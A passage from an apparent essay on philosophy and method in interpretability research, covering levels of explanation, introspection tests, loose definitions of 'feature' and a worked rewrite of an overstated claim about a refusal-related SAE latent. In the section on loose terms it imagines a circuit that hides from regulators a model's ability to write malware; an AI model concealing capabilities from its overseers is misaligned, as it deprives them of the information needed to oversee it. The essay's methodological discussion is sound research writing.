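This would exclude most existing work from the field if it were used as a rule, including the indirect-object circuit, which leaves the MLPs unexplained. It makes more sense as a goal. It also assumes that a network contains one true explanation to match, which Williams and colleagues question. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only real level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs. So researchers would have to say how close "≈" has to be before any explanation could fail their test.

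Philosophy helps most when a distinction leads to a different experiment, as it did in research on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured how accurately models described themselves. Williams and colleagues recount how philosophers pointed out that accuracy isn't enough to show introspection, since a model could describe itself accurately using only general information about systems like it. Researchers then ran a test that a model could fail even if its self-descriptions were accurate. They checked whether it could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs.

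### The case for loose terms

Young sciences often use terms they can't yet define. Geneticists mapped genes onto chromosomes decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and a strict definition of "gene" in 1915 might well have been wrong.

Interpretability also has a precise concept that could have misled researchers, the selectivity score that Morcos and colleagues used for neurons. The score has an exact formula, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered to a network's overall accuracy. If the field had agreed in 2018 that a feature was a highly selective neuron, it would have had no word for what SAEs later found. Even Smith grants that wrong models can be useful starting points. The superposition hypothesis was vague, but it led researchers to build SAEs and find latents they could test.

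Geneticists had strict tests for genes even though they defined "gene" loosely. They crossed flies or plants, counted the offspring, and could reject a proposed gene if the counts didn't fit it. Interpretability researchers can also leave "feature" loosely defined, provided that they state in each paper what result would show that the proposed feature isn't there.

Loosely defined terms do harm when people act on the label instead of the experimental result. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might label "deceptive" because each withholds information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third responds to descriptions of chest pain by sending the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A developer who removed every "deception circuit" would make the model worse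 in the last two cases. On the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, and finding that a circuit withholds information doesn't establish either the intent or the false belief.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

"Latent 2071 is the model's feature for harmful requests, and it controls refusal" is an invented example of a familiar kind of claim. It is hard to say what result would contradict it, although it sounds like a finding.

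"The model's feature" suggests that there is only one and that it belongs to the model, when the latent comes from one SAE and might not reappear with another seed. "For harmful requests" probably rests on the texts that activate the latent most, and those may have a topic in common as well as harm. The earlier probe example suggests a check, which is to include questions about the history of gunpowder and requests for help with tax fraud. "Controls" needs an intervention, a size and something to compare it with. A testable version might read:

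> On 500 new requests in which topic and harm vary independently, latent 2071 of our layer-12 SAE will be active on at least 80% of the harmful requests and at most 10% of the harmless ones. Setting it to zero will lower the refusal rate on the harmful requests by at least 20 percentage points, and by at least twice as much as zeroing any of 50 other latents that are active equally often.

Every number here could turn out to be wrong. If the latent responds to weapons, it won't activate on the tax fraud. If it only accompanies harm, zeroing it should have no more effect than zeroing the other latents. Another part of the model could also compensate for the zeroed latent and hide a real effect, so a failed prediction wouldn't show that the latent is unused. The new version leaves out whether the model has other routes to refusal, because the experiment wouldn't test that.

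A similar exercise could measure how ambiguous the field's claims are. Someone could take 50 published claims, remove the method descriptions, and ask several teams separately what result would refute each one. If the teams' tests mostly give the same verdict, the words are clear enough to work with. If a claim would pass one team's test and fail another's, as the claim about Tuesday would, its authors need to say which test they meant. Unlike the audit by Joshi and colleagues, this wouldn't require anyone to decide beforehand what "encodes" implies.
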